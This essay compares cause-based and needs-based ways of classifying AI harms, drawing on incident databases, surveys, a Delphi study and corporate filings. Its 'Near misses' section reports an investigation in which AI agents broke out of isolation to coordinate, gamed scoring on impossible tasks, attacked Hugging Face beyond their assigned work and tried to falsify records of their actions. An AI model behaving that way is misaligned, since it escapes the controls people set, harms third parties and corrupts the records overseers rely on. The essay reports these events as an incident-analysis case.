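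Somebody deciding what help to offer victims would learn very little from the label "malicious use", because it covers harms that need different remedies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions a scam that cost $25.6 million. Reimbursement would help a defrauded company, but not a teenager whose classmates are sharing fake pictures of her, who might need a counsellor.

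The kind of harm also affects which preventive measures work. Li and colleagues recommend software that detects AI-generated content and records that show where a file came from. These could stop an employee from obeying a fake boss. They are less useful against fake pornography because, as Michelle Ding and Harini Suresh argue, a fake can do harm even when people can tell it is fake. The classmates may know the pictures are fake and share them anyway. For political stories, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that the main obstacle for liars is distributing falsehoods, not making them. If so, social media companies may be able to do more to prevent harm than developers of image generators.

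The main weakness of the argument from prevention is that people need to know which harm they are trying to prevent, as well as what causes it. Even if preventing harm were the only purpose of a taxonomy, and people could prevent harm only by acting on causes, it wouldn't follow that they should sort risks by cause alone.

Restricting a tool can still be worthwhile. After an uproar over sexualised images made with its chatbot Grok, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers. TIME reported that xAI also said it had blocked users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Such measures can prevent new pictures, but they don't help people whose pictures are already circulating.

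### One loss with several causes

People can also suffer the same loss for different reasons. In Arkansas, an algorithm decided how many hours of home care disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Because it mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, its calculations were wrong for more than 19% of recipients. NarxCare, another American system, scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Doctors who fear losing their licences rely heavily on the score, and some patients with severe pain struggle to get medication they need.

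CSET classifies the Arkansas case as an AI failure and NarxCare as a failure of human oversight. The distinction is useful because correcting the software would fix the problem in Arkansas, while doctors using NarxCare would also need assurance that they could safely overrule it. But patients in both cases lost health care and needed a quick way to get it back.

### Helping people whatever the cause

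Compensation, safety nets and resilience can reduce harm even when its cause is unknown. Suppose 1,000 families in a city fall behind on their rent each year because their benefits stop by mistake. Software errors cause 500 cases, staff errors 300 and cyberattacks 200. Correcting the software would protect at most 500 families. Emergency loans that work for 80% of families would protect 800. An official who sorted the cases by cause would see three problems and might overlook the loans.

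A defender of the argument could reply that having no savings is also a cause of eviction, so the loans do act on a cause. That is true, but the MIT causal taxonomy, CSET's six mechanisms and Critch and Russell's types describe what systems, developers and users do, not whether a family has savings. If "cause" includes every condition that makes people vulnerable, the second premise holds, but it no longer supports the cause-based taxonomies that people use.

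A more serious objection is that some losses can't be repaired. Paying Dutch parents €30,000 doesn't give back the years they lost with their children, and after human extinction there would be nobody to compensate. Prevention can also be much cheaper. If the same software error made thousands of people miss hospital appointments, correcting it might do far more good than providing the loans.

Safety nets can also weaken a developer's incentive to prevent harm if taxpayers cover the damage. A government could recover the money from whoever was responsible, but it would first have to establish the cause, and even that might not be enough. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined responses to incidents in the AI Incident Database and found that an identifiable responsible party doesn't necessarily lead to more accountability. Responses depended heavily on who built the technology, who was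 harmed and how badly. Victims would therefore be better off if they could get help before blame was settled.

Helping victims can also reveal causes. In Arkansas, people kept complaining, but neither the agency nor the software's supplier found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code. CSET recommends that organisations using AI offer complaint procedures with human review, partly because many people can't afford to sue. If a complaints office recorded what people had lost as well as what they thought had gone wrong, it could notice that many had suddenly lost home care, even before anyone knew why.

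### When harm depends on the user

A precise description of what a system did is sometimes not enough to predict the harm. For *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) surveyed 283 people who had personal experience of mental health difficulties and said a chatbot had affected them badly. From 290 of their accounts, the researchers developed a taxonomy of psychological risks that separately lists 19 AI behaviours, 21 psychological impacts and 15 contexts (the user's circumstances).

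One participant described a chatbot that gave potentially harmful diet plans to someone with an eating disorder. Many other users could read the same plans without harm. A developer who recorded only the behaviour might stop the chatbot from discussing diets at all, which would be a loss to those users. Recording the context too could help the developer make it respond differently to signs of an eating disorder.

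The context plays much the same role as a conversion factor in the capability approach. It can also help explain why a harm is severe. In 51% of the accounts, the experience interfered with daily activities, and in 7.6% the effects lasted up to a year or more. These figures show that some of these harms are more than brief annoyances. They don't measure how often chatbots harm people, because the survey accepted only people who had already had a bad experience. They also rely on participants' own judgement that the chatbot was to blame.

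### What "autonomy" means in incident data

Recording harm separately from cause helps only if the harm categories describe losses. According to Li and colleagues, autonomy was the most common category of harm from generative AI. A reader who understood "autonomy" in Doyal and Gough's sense, as the ability to make informed choices, might conclude that generative AI mostly damages people's ability to run their own lives.

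The data don't support this conclusion. Of the 178 autonomy harms, 108 were impersonation or identity theft and 69 were violations of copyright, other intellectual property or personality rights (rights over one's name, voice and likeness). Only one was "autonomy/agency loss". Li and colleagues explain in an appendix that they took the category from Abercrombie and colleagues. It is a reasonable category for lawyers grouping violations of control over one's identity or work, but it doesn't match what theorists of need mean by autonomy.

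Impersonation is also closer to a method than to a loss. A singer whose cloned voice advertises a sham product can still make informed choices, though she may lose work and the trust of her fans. A man who sends his savings to someone using that voice has made a badly informed choice and may lose his economic security. A needs-based taxonomy would record different harms in these two cases. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues also found in 2024 that harm to autonomy was the most common kind, but the two findings agree only if both teams used "autonomy" in the same sense.

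### One label for the cause and one for the harm

A database can answer both kinds of question if each incident has one label for its cause and another for its harm. The table applies CSET's mechanisms and, where they fit, Doyal and Gough's needs to some real incidents:

| Incident | Cause | Person harmed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone makes fake pornography of a student | Harm by design or misuse | The student | Loss of mental health and perhaps close relationships |
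| Starbucks's software gives workers unpredictable shifts | Integration harm | The workers | Loss of economic security |
| Arkansas's algorithm cuts home care | AI failure | Disabled residents | Loss of health care |
| Doctors defer to NarxCare's scores | Failure of human oversight | Patients in pain | Loss of health care |
| A lawyer submits cases that ChatGPT invented | AI failure and failure of human oversight | The lawyer | Damage to reputation |
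| | | The lawyer's client | Damage to the client's case |

Readers could sort this table by cause to choose a technical fix, or by harm to plan help for patients. Sorting by harm would put Arkansas next to NarxCare.

The final case, from Colorado, shows why it is also useful to identify who was harmed. In *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a presentation of their study, Li and Bickersteth code it with two failure modes (hallucination and improper use), two harms (reputational, and human rights and civil liberties) and two victims. If a database stores these as separate lists, a reader can't tell which victim suffered which harm, but they can if each victim has a separate row. The harm labels would also need additions, because Doyal and Gough's list includes neither damage to reputation nor an unfair hearing.

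Some researchers already separate causes from harms. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) does so for 202 privacy and ethical incidents, and records who was responsible for each incident and who disclosed it. The AI Incident Database lets people apply independent taxonomies to the same incidents, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* reviews two such taxonomies. Separating causes from harms is therefore feasible, but it has drawbacks.

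Sorting incidents by cause as well as harm gives coders more to disagree about. If two coders choose the same cause 80% of the time and the same harm 80% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on both only 64% of the time. Coders also need rules for missing information. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, requires coders to support every label with an exact quotation from the source, and otherwise to record "unknown" or "unclear". It excludes hypothetical harms.

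Li and colleagues instead assumed the worst case when reports didn't establish whether harm had occurred. When a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, they coded the case as if the decision had been wrong. The stricter rule would have required a source that reported harm. That rule is better for counting harms that have happened, but assuming the worst may be more useful to a developer looking for dangers, as long as the database marks those harms as hypothetical.

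Detailed labels also divide the data finely. With 14 failure modes and 41 harms, there are 574 possible pairs, more than the 499 incidents that Li and colleagues studied. The three lists by Chandra and colleagues allow 5,985 combinations, but there were only 290 accounts. Most combinations must therefore be empty or rare, so a combination's absence from the data is poor evidence that it can't happen.

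More labels also mean more work. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the tracker uses language models because human review is becoming impractical as reports multiply. These models can invent details, and they sometimes give most incidents similar ratings instead of using the full scale. Having them add a second label would take little extra work, but people would still need to check a sample of the results.

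A small database could limit these drawbacks by starting with broad categories. Combining CSET's six mechanisms with Doyal and Gough's eleven intermediate needs would give 66 combinations, plus a few for harms that the needs don't cover. Its editors could add narrower labels once they had enough incidents to fill them.

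## What each kind of taxonomy leaves out

Anyone who builds a database that labels harms by need has to decide what to do with harms that fit no need. If they use the MIT repository's 24 subdomains instead, people can lose things that no subdomain covers. Checking each list of categories against the other gives a rough idea of how large each gap is.

### Needs that MIT's subdomains miss

The table below is original to this reference. It lists Doyal and Gough's eleven intermediate needs and two of Nussbaum's capabilities, play and living with other species, which have no counterpart among the eleven. Each is matched to the closest MIT subdomain, based on Slattery and colleagues' short definitions.

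| Need | Closest subdomain | What the definition includes | Example of what it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean water and nutritious food | None | | Software wrongly stops food benefits |
| Protective housing | None | | A family is evicted over a false debt |
| Safe working conditions | Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | Worse or exploitative jobs | A warehouse robot injures a worker |
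| Safe physical surroundings | Environmental harm | Damage from data centres and AI hardware | Software fails to detect a chemical leak |
| Safe childbirth and birth control | None | | A chatbot gives wrong advice about contraception |
| Suitable health care | Overreliance and unsafe use | Relying on AI in a medical emergency | An algorithm cuts a patient's home care |
| A secure childhood | Exposure to toxic content | Child sexual abuse material | Officials take a child from home |
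| Significant primary relationships | Overreliance and unsafe use | Social ties that weaken because people rely on AI | A couple divorces because of a false debt |
| Physical security | Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | Weapons and mass harm | A stalker uses AI to find one victim |
| Economic security | Increased inequality and decline in employment quality; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Lost jobs and fraud | Benefits stop by mistake |
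| Appropriate education | Loss of human agency and autonomy | People becoming "cognitively enfeebled" | A faulty exam grade keeps a pupil out of university |
| Play | None | | Scheduling software leaves no predictable free time |
| Other species | Environmental harm | Damage from data centres and AI hardware | Farm machinery kills wildlife |

The MIT definitions don't mention four of the thirteen needs. They cover the other nine only partly, because each definition describes only some of the ways people can lose what they need. For example, the subdomain on overreliance includes friendships that fade because someone mostly talks to a chatbot, but not the marriages that ended in the Dutch benefits scandal.

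Some of these judgements are debatable. A generous reader could put polluted drinking water under environmental harm, although the definition mentions only energy use, materials and carbon footprints. The definition of false information also mentions the "physical, emotional, or material harms" that people can suffer by acting on it, which could cover almost any harm.

MIT's editors could still classify every example in the last column. If software wrongly stopped a family's food benefits, they could choose "lack of capability or robustness". But the subdomains wouldn't show how often AI had left people hungry. The MIT incident tracker's separate ratings for physical and financial harm would narrow the search, but they wouldn't single out hunger.

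### Subdomains that match no need

The next table, also original to this reference, sorts the 24 subdomains by what their definitions describe. It counts health and autonomy, Doyal and Gough's two basic needs, along with the thirteen above. ("Capabilities" in the subdomain names means what a system can do.)

| What the definition describes | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| A threat to a particular need (9) | Exposure to toxic content; false or misleading information; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy; inequality and employment quality; devaluation of human effort; environmental harm |
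| Unequal treatment or loss of privacy (3) | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; unequal performance across groups; compromise of privacy |
| Damage to a society (3) | Pollution of the information ecosystem; disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; power centralisation |
| A condition that could threaten almost any need (8) | AI system security vulnerabilities; competitive dynamics; governance failure; AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; multi-agent risks |
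| Harm to an AI system (1) | AI welfare and rights |

Fifteen of the 24 subdomains therefore do not have their own corresponding need. A needs-based taxonomy could include some of them with small additions. Nussbaum's capability of affiliation covers unfair treatment, and Doyal and Gough's societal preconditions cover much of the damage to societies. Privacy would probably require a new heading.

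The eight conditions are harder to accommodate. They made up about 38% of the 1,612 risks in one version of the repository. A list of needs reasonably omits them because they are causes of harm rather than harms. But a company using the list as a checklist might never ask whether outsiders can understand its system, or whether pressure from rivals is making it careless.

### Harms that few people look for

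A harm can have a category in a taxonomy and still get little attention. Overreliance has its own MIT subdomain, yet *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) found that AI developers and engineers seldom mention two of its likely effects: addiction to AI systems and deskilling, in which people lose a skill because they leave the work to AI.

Chalkidis and Søgaard searched for keywords in the technical documents that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and four other developers published between 2022 and 2025. They also searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only 10 concerned threats to people's thinking or mental health. Two of those were about addiction, and none was about deskilling.

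Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons, though they acknowledge that the list relies heavily on their own perception. Developers have to comply with existing laws, which cover discrimination and illegal content. They also have a commercial interest in products that people trust and use often. Some harms are more tangible than others, and researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress. Universities tend to study the topics that industry chooses. The point about tangibility is the most convincing, because anyone can label a toxic sentence in a model's output, whereas a weakened skill appears only in the user, perhaps months later.

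The search would have missed papers that discuss these problems using different terms, and psychologists and education researchers mostly publish elsewhere. The result is good evidence that engineers neglect deskilling and addiction, but not that everyone does.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared what developers and researchers worry about with what incident databases record. They collected 461,181 model cards (documents that describe AI models) from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Only 14% of the cards had a section related to risk, and most of those sections contained nothing substantial. In 52,983 cases, the developer had not filled in the template's section on risk.

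Rao and colleagues used a language model to extract the risks and sort them into MIT's seven domains. They did the same for 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, and used MIT's own labels for 967 risks in its repository. Four of the domains show large differences:

| Domain | Developers' model cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
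| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Human–computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers mostly wrote about bias and technical faults, which together account for about half of the incidents. They rarely mentioned misuse of any kind, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. It is much harder for a developer to predict what a criminal will do with a model than to test whether the model misreads long texts.

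The figures for socioeconomic and environmental harm are harder to interpret. Rao and colleagues consider researchers' concern with these harms forward-looking, because the harms develop slowly, are hard to trace and seldom make the news. That is plausible, but the data would look the same if researchers were exaggerating, since a harm can make up a small share of recorded incidents either because it is rare or because it is common but goes unrecorded.

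Asking the people affected might help to distinguish between these explanations. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for complaints and fears about AI. The model selected 575,000 posts, but about 30% of the 50 that were checked did not describe an AI harm, so the true number is probably nearer 400,000. The model then grouped the posts' topics into 12 categories and 47 subcategories without using an existing taxonomy.

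Two researchers compared the result with MIT's list. The Reddit categories fully covered 13 of the 24 subdomains and partly covered eight. They did not cover power centralisation, environmental harm or AI welfare, which appeared in too few posts to get a category. This is unsurprising because more than 70% of the posts were about harm to the person writing. Someone can notice when a chatbot gives them bad tax advice, but they can't notice in the same way that a few companies are gaining too much power over the economy.

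The Reddit list also includes harms that MIT's does not name separately. About 8,500 posts expressed grief over a chatbot that a company had changed or withdrawn. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Other posts came from delivery drivers who couldn't predict the pay an algorithm would set, and from employees whose managers made them use AI tools that created more work.

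Reddit posts can't show how common any of these harms are. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and well educated, and the largest category, at 45% of posts, was simple frustration. The complaints also don't amount to a list of needs. None of the 47 subcategories is about food, housing or health care, and several are faults such as software crashes. People who have lost their home care because of an algorithm may not know that an algorithm was involved, and may not use Reddit.

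### Why slow harms rarely become incidents

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, list six filters that a harm must pass before it enters a public database. Consider a translator in Portugal whose clients gradually switch to machine translation:

1. Detection: somebody has to be able to notice the harm. Her income falls a little each month, as it has done before.
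2. Attribution: somebody has to recognise AI as the cause. Her clients stop sending work without explaining why.
3. Recording: somebody has to create a record that survives. She is self-employed, so there is no dismissal letter.
4. Disclosure: the record has to reach somebody who will report it. She tells only her husband and her accountant.
5. Capture: the database has to pick up the report. Its contributors may not read Portuguese newspapers.
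6. Scope: the report has to fit the database's definitions. An article about the decline of translation describes a trend, and the editors want events.

A harm must pass all six filters to enter the database, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a fatal crash involving a driverless car has a 90% chance of passing each filter, and a lost livelihood like the translator's has a 50% chance. About 53% of the crashes would enter the database, but only 1.6% of the lost livelihoods. These percentages are invented, and real ones would differ from filter to filter, but they show how moderate obstacles can keep a common harm almost entirely out of the database.

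Weakened skills are even less likely to qualify. A junior doctor who always accepts an AI system's reading of a scan may never learn to read one unaided, but this harm doesn't happen on any particular day. Jiao and colleagues make the same point about children who become dependent on chatbots or have trouble controlling their emotions. Every case reached Jiao and colleagues through a journalist, a lawyer, a regulator or a company, so their records also contain no accounts from the children themselves.

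Relabelling the records by need doesn't recover these harms, because if the translator isn't in the database, she won't appear under any category. It could even mislead readers into thinking that AI threatens livelihoods mainly through fraud, since the heading "economic security" would contain mostly scams and sudden dismissals.

A list of needs is more useful before anyone collects the data, because researchers can use it to decide what to measure. A statistics office could track translators' incomes, or test how well doctors read scans without help. Supporters of the basic needs approach similarly wanted governments to track access to clean water. It is still difficult to establish that AI caused a change, which usually requires a comparison with similar people who were less exposed to AI.

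Mengesha and colleagues propose a standard form for such questions: how many harms of a given kind happen in a given period among a given group with a given exposure? They tried it on Americans who sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and asked in how many conversations the chatbot encouraged such acts or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of these cases came from a few reports about large numbers of people, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its users. If a company publishes its own statistics, they can therefore reveal far more than press reports about individuals.

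### Near misses

Near misses are the best argument against sorting AI risks by need alone. A list of losses has no place for an event in which nobody lost anything, even if that event was an urgent warning.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened in July 2026 when OpenAI tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) on cybersecurity exercises. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, even though they recognised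 that this was outside their assigned tasks. They also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale.

The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that were often unreliable. Their figures are approximate, and a small part of the agents' activity was missing from their data. But these limits don't cast doubt on the main facts.

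The break-in at Hugging Face was real, so it would not count as a near miss under European cybersecurity law. *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management* (2025) explains that the law reserves that term for an event that somebody "successfully prevented". The break-in was a near miss only in relation to human needs. The company no doubt spent time and money on repairs, but there is no sign that anybody lost their health, home or livelihood because of the attack. One of the investigators nevertheless called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

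Other fields take such warnings seriously. The US National Institutes of Health counts any escape of an organism from containment as an incident, even if it came nowhere near making someone ill, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes international aviation rules that require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame. The reason is partly statistical. If one in every 100 failures of a given kind causes serious harm, people who record only the harm will on average miss 99 warnings before they record anything.

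A defender of needs-based sorting could reply that analysts should record the needs an event might have threatened. Some databases already allow for this. CSET's taxonomy separates realised from potential harm, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes. The OECD's monitor also lists "hazards", which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. It held 5,312 of them alongside 9,218 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote.

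Classifying a failure by the needs it could have threatened works well when the threat is specific. If a driverless car stops a few centimetres from a child, the potential harm is clearly injury or death. The method works badly for the Hugging Face attack. Agents that cooperate to break into computers could interrupt health care if they attacked a hospital, wages if they attacked a bank, and clean water if they attacked a waterworks. An analyst would have to list almost every need, and a regulator would learn very little from the list. It would be more useful to know that the agents got around their isolation, cooperated without permission and tampered with records.

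Sorting by cause also groups similar warnings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had disclosed similar escapes and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log them systematically and to investigate how training and deployment produced the motives behind the most serious ones. A database organized only by needs would scatter these events or leave them out.

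The objection shows that needs shouldn't be the only way to classify incidents, but it doesn't show that they are the wrong categories for harm. The attack revealed an existing danger, and an analyst who recorded it as a loss of health care would be describing a loss that didn't happen.

### Animals and AI systems

Nussbaum's list treats living with other species as a human capability. If an automated ventilation system fails and 20,000 hens suffocate, an analyst using her list would count the deaths only through their effects on people, such as the farmer's lost income and perhaps a neighbour's distress.

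The MIT taxonomy is no better, because none of its 24 short definitions mentions animals. The accident would therefore fall under "lack of capability or robustness". If the system worked perfectly and let the farmer crowd more hens into the same space, the harm to the hens would be hard to place in any subdomain.

A theory of needs is fairly easy to extend to animals. Hens need water, air and room to move, and a vet can check whether they have them. Doyal and Gough's derivation doesn't apply to animals, because it starts from people's interest in taking part in social life, but Nussbaum's does. She later argued for animal entitlements, most fully in *Justice for Animals* (2023). A taxonomy could therefore include animals as possible victims and give them their own short list of needs.

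Harms to AI systems are harder to classify. The MIT taxonomy has a subdomain for AI welfare and rights, but it contains less than 1% of the risks. Its definition refers to "potentially sentient" systems, meaning systems that might be able to feel, and doesn't specify what could harm them. Doyal and Gough's list doesn't help, because software doesn't need housing or nutritious food. Even someone convinced that a chatbot could suffer might not know whether deleting it, retraining it or making it talk to abusive users would be bad for it. Including the subdomain keeps the question from being forgotten, but nobody could yet give a reliable list of the harms that belong in it.

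### Whether institutions matter only as satisfiers

AI can also damage courts, elections, newspapers and universities. A defender of needs-based sorting could call these satisfiers. On this view, a court matters because it protects people, much as a house matters because it shelters them. Damage to a court would then be bad only if it left somebody's needs unmet, so a taxonomy could record the unmet needs and leave out the court.

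This reply explains why some losses to institutions don't matter. If the Dutch tax authorities had lost the money for their fraud operation, families would have been better off. The reply is also right about cases where there is a good substitute. If a bank fails and another takes over every account without interruption, its customers have lost nothing they needed.

An institution can weaken long before anyone's needs go unmet. Suppose someone circulates convincing fake recordings of judges taking bribes, and half the country stops trusting the courts. Few of those people may need a court in the next year, so a record of unmet needs would stay almost empty during that time. By the time it began to fill, trust might be very hard to restore. Even if courts matter only because people need them, there is reason to monitor the condition of the courts directly.

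The losses can also be too small to notice in any one person. Suppose a city's only newspaper closes because readers get AI summaries of its articles instead. None of the 500,000 residents falls below a threshold for any need, but nobody attends council meetings now, and corruption becomes easier. An analyst who looked only at individuals would miss this harm. Doyal and Gough's societal preconditions would cover it if their definition of political authority included a working press.

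Some people also value institutions for their own sake. If software decided criminal cases as fairly as juries do, defendants would be just as safe, but many people would still think something had been lost when citizens no longer judged one another. A defender of needs-based taxonomies could classify this as a loss of political participation, which Nussbaum's list includes. That seems adequate for juries but less convincing for a monastery, or for a theatre that performs in a dying language, because few people take part in these and nobody needs them to avoid serious harm.

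Institutions matter mostly because they are satisfiers, but that is a poor reason to leave them out of a database. An analyst could list a court as the damaged party, describe the damage as lost trust, and add the needs that the court protects, such as physical and economic security. Anyone who denied that courts have value of their own could still use that record, because it would show whose needs were at risk.

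## How the choice of taxonomy changes which risks come first

To rank risks, a regulator has to decide what counts as one risk, whose losses to include, and how to compare a large loss to one person with small losses to many. Two recent studies both started from the MIT repository's 24 subdomains but show very different priorities.

### What 272 experts put first

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times. After each round, they see the group's anonymous answers and reasons and can change their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

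The experts rated only risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), to show how much harm they expected over five years. They did this once on the assumption that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and again on the assumption that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These five risks had the highest average severity without new efforts:

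| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities (what a system can do) | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

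Without new efforts, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic efforts, five stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

These percentages may be too high, because the participants were specialists in AI risk, who often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records. But some of their estimates might have been higher if they had answered after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Only 34 of them rated environmental harm. The order within the top five means very little, since only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth.

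Competitive dynamics ties for first place, although it harms people only indirectly. The experts' definition was a race between developers or states, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". Those systems might then harm people through a cyberattack or false medical advice, which both have their own entries. An expert who expected a race to end in a terrible cyberattack could therefore have counted the same deaths under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some categories overlap. They also warn readers not to infer that at least one catastrophe is very likely, because they didn't ask about that and the risks are probably correlated.

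A harm-based ranking would have no row for competitive dynamics, and would instead count their effects under deaths, lost income and other harms. That would avoid some double counting, but it would also hide the fact that slowing a race might reduce several harms at once.

The order also depends on how one summarises the answers. An average treats the five severity levels as evenly spaced, so a risk with equal chances of negligible and catastrophic harm scores 3, the same as a risk that is certain to do "substantial" harm (1 to 99 casualties, for physical harm). Ranking by the chance of catastrophe instead puts AI systems that pursue their own goals (about 17%) ahead of false information, though these systems aren't in the top five by average severity.

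Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Cyberattacks and weapons came first, chosen by 27%, followed by power centralisation (24%) and disinformation, surveillance and influence (22%). Overreliance and unsafe use came eighth on this question but 20th by severity. The ranks may differ partly because experts could now choose risks outside their expertise.

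### A million deaths or $100 billion

The severity scale describes each level in ten areas of harm. Physical harm is catastrophic if it kills more than a million people or threatens humanity's existence, and financial loss is catastrophic at $100 billion or more. "Authoritarian lock-in" is also rated catastrophic.

If the lowest death toll and the lowest financial loss rated catastrophic are equally severe, one death is equivalent to $100,000. Further down the scale, 1 to 99 casualties share a level with losses of $1 million to $100 million, or roughly $1 million each. The comparison is crude because the levels are wide, but a death seems to be equivalent to less money in a bigger disaster. US government agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which would make a million deaths equivalent to over $10 trillion.

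Saeri and colleagues recognise that the levels may not match across areas, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths. They raised the financial limit from $10 billion because some risks already cost more than that each year. This left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level.

Under a theory of need, the exchange rate isn't the only problem, because a sum of money doesn't show what anybody has lost. If technology shares lose $100 billion in value, rich investors may bear most of the loss and few people will go hungry. If 50 million poor families lose $2,000 each, the total is the same, but many of them could go hungry or lose their homes. Doyal and Gough would measure how many people fell below the threshold for each need, and how far, so the investors' losses would mostly be irrelevant.

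Nobody can redo the ranking on this basis, because the experts gave one set of percentages for all ten areas together. An expert who gave false information a 13% chance of causing a catastrophe might have been thinking of deaths, a market crash or a collapse of public trust. A future study could ask for separate estimates of deaths, people made destitute and people deprived of political freedom, but this would add questions to a survey that already covered 24 risks in two scenarios.

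The same problem affects the ranking of industries. The experts judged information, finance and national security the most vulnerable, and gave lower ratings to agriculture and food services, where companies use less AI. These ratings measure how exposed each industry is, not how badly people would fare if it stopped working. Films, for example, belong to the information sector, and most people could manage without them for much longer than without food.

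### What companies tell investors

American law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to disclose their "material" risks. Under financial materiality, a risk is material if a reasonable investor would think it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or keep shares. Under impact materiality, a company should disclose risks to the people its activities affect, even if those risks never cost it anything, and under double materiality it should disclose both kinds of risk.

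Defenders of financial materiality argue that harm to other people eventually costs the company money, through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. If so, investors' interests would be a reasonable guide to everyone else's. *Whose Risks Count?* tests this on 1,901 incidents involving companies with filings from both before and after the incident. The researchers used language models to assign incidents and filing passages to the 24 subdomains, and people checked samples. An incident counted as disclosed if the company mentioned that type of risk beforehand or in its next filing, or reported the incident itself.

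Companies had disclosed the risk types involved in 67% of system failures, which include security vulnerabilities, false information and unreliable systems. They had done so for 2% of social system harms, which consist of disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, and power centralisation.

Two incidents from November 2024 illustrate the difference. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about. Changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, threatening their income and press freedom. Alphabet mentioned no risk of that type in its filings before or after the incident.

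Differences in which companies had which incidents don't fully explain the gap. Among the 13 companies that had both kinds of incident, those whose filings had covered system failures beforehand had rarely covered social system harms, and the rates of earlier disclosure differed by 52 percentage points. The study can't establish whether the undisclosed harms cost companies nothing or whether companies failed to report the cost. It also excludes private companies such as OpenAI.

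In the Delphi study, all three social system harms are among the experts' top five concerns. Both studies use the same subdomains, so the categories can't explain why companies tell investors so little about these harms. More likely, the experts were considering harm to everyone, while companies were considering harm to themselves.

The width of the categories matters too, even when the companies' disclosures stay the same. Half of the incidents belonged to a subdomain that the company never disclosed. When the researchers matched incidents and filings by MIT's seven broad domains instead, the share without a matching disclosure fell to 42%. It fell to 26% when a company got credit for mentioning any AI harm at all.

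Impact materiality would bring more harms into the filings, but companies would still need a way to decide which were serious. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk for only 8 of 150 incidents in which its AI systems injured workers or failed users. One injury is unlikely to matter to investors in a company that size, but the worker may lose their health and income. A threshold for each need would give companies a standard that doesn't depend on their size.

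*Whose Risks Count?* also recommends that public authorities use measures such as fines to turn harm to other people into a financial risk for the company. This could work without changing what investors care about. But companies would focus most on the harms that carried the largest fines, so the authorities would have to rank the harms themselves.

### How far people fall

Economists had to solve a similar ranking problem in Kenya. Its development plan for 1979 to 1983 relied heavily on the basic needs approach, and Erik Thorbecke, who was advising the government, wanted to measure how short of food poor households were. Working with Joel Greer and James Foster, he developed an index that the World Bank now reports regularly. Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (2010), in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures*, give the formula, which is usually written as:

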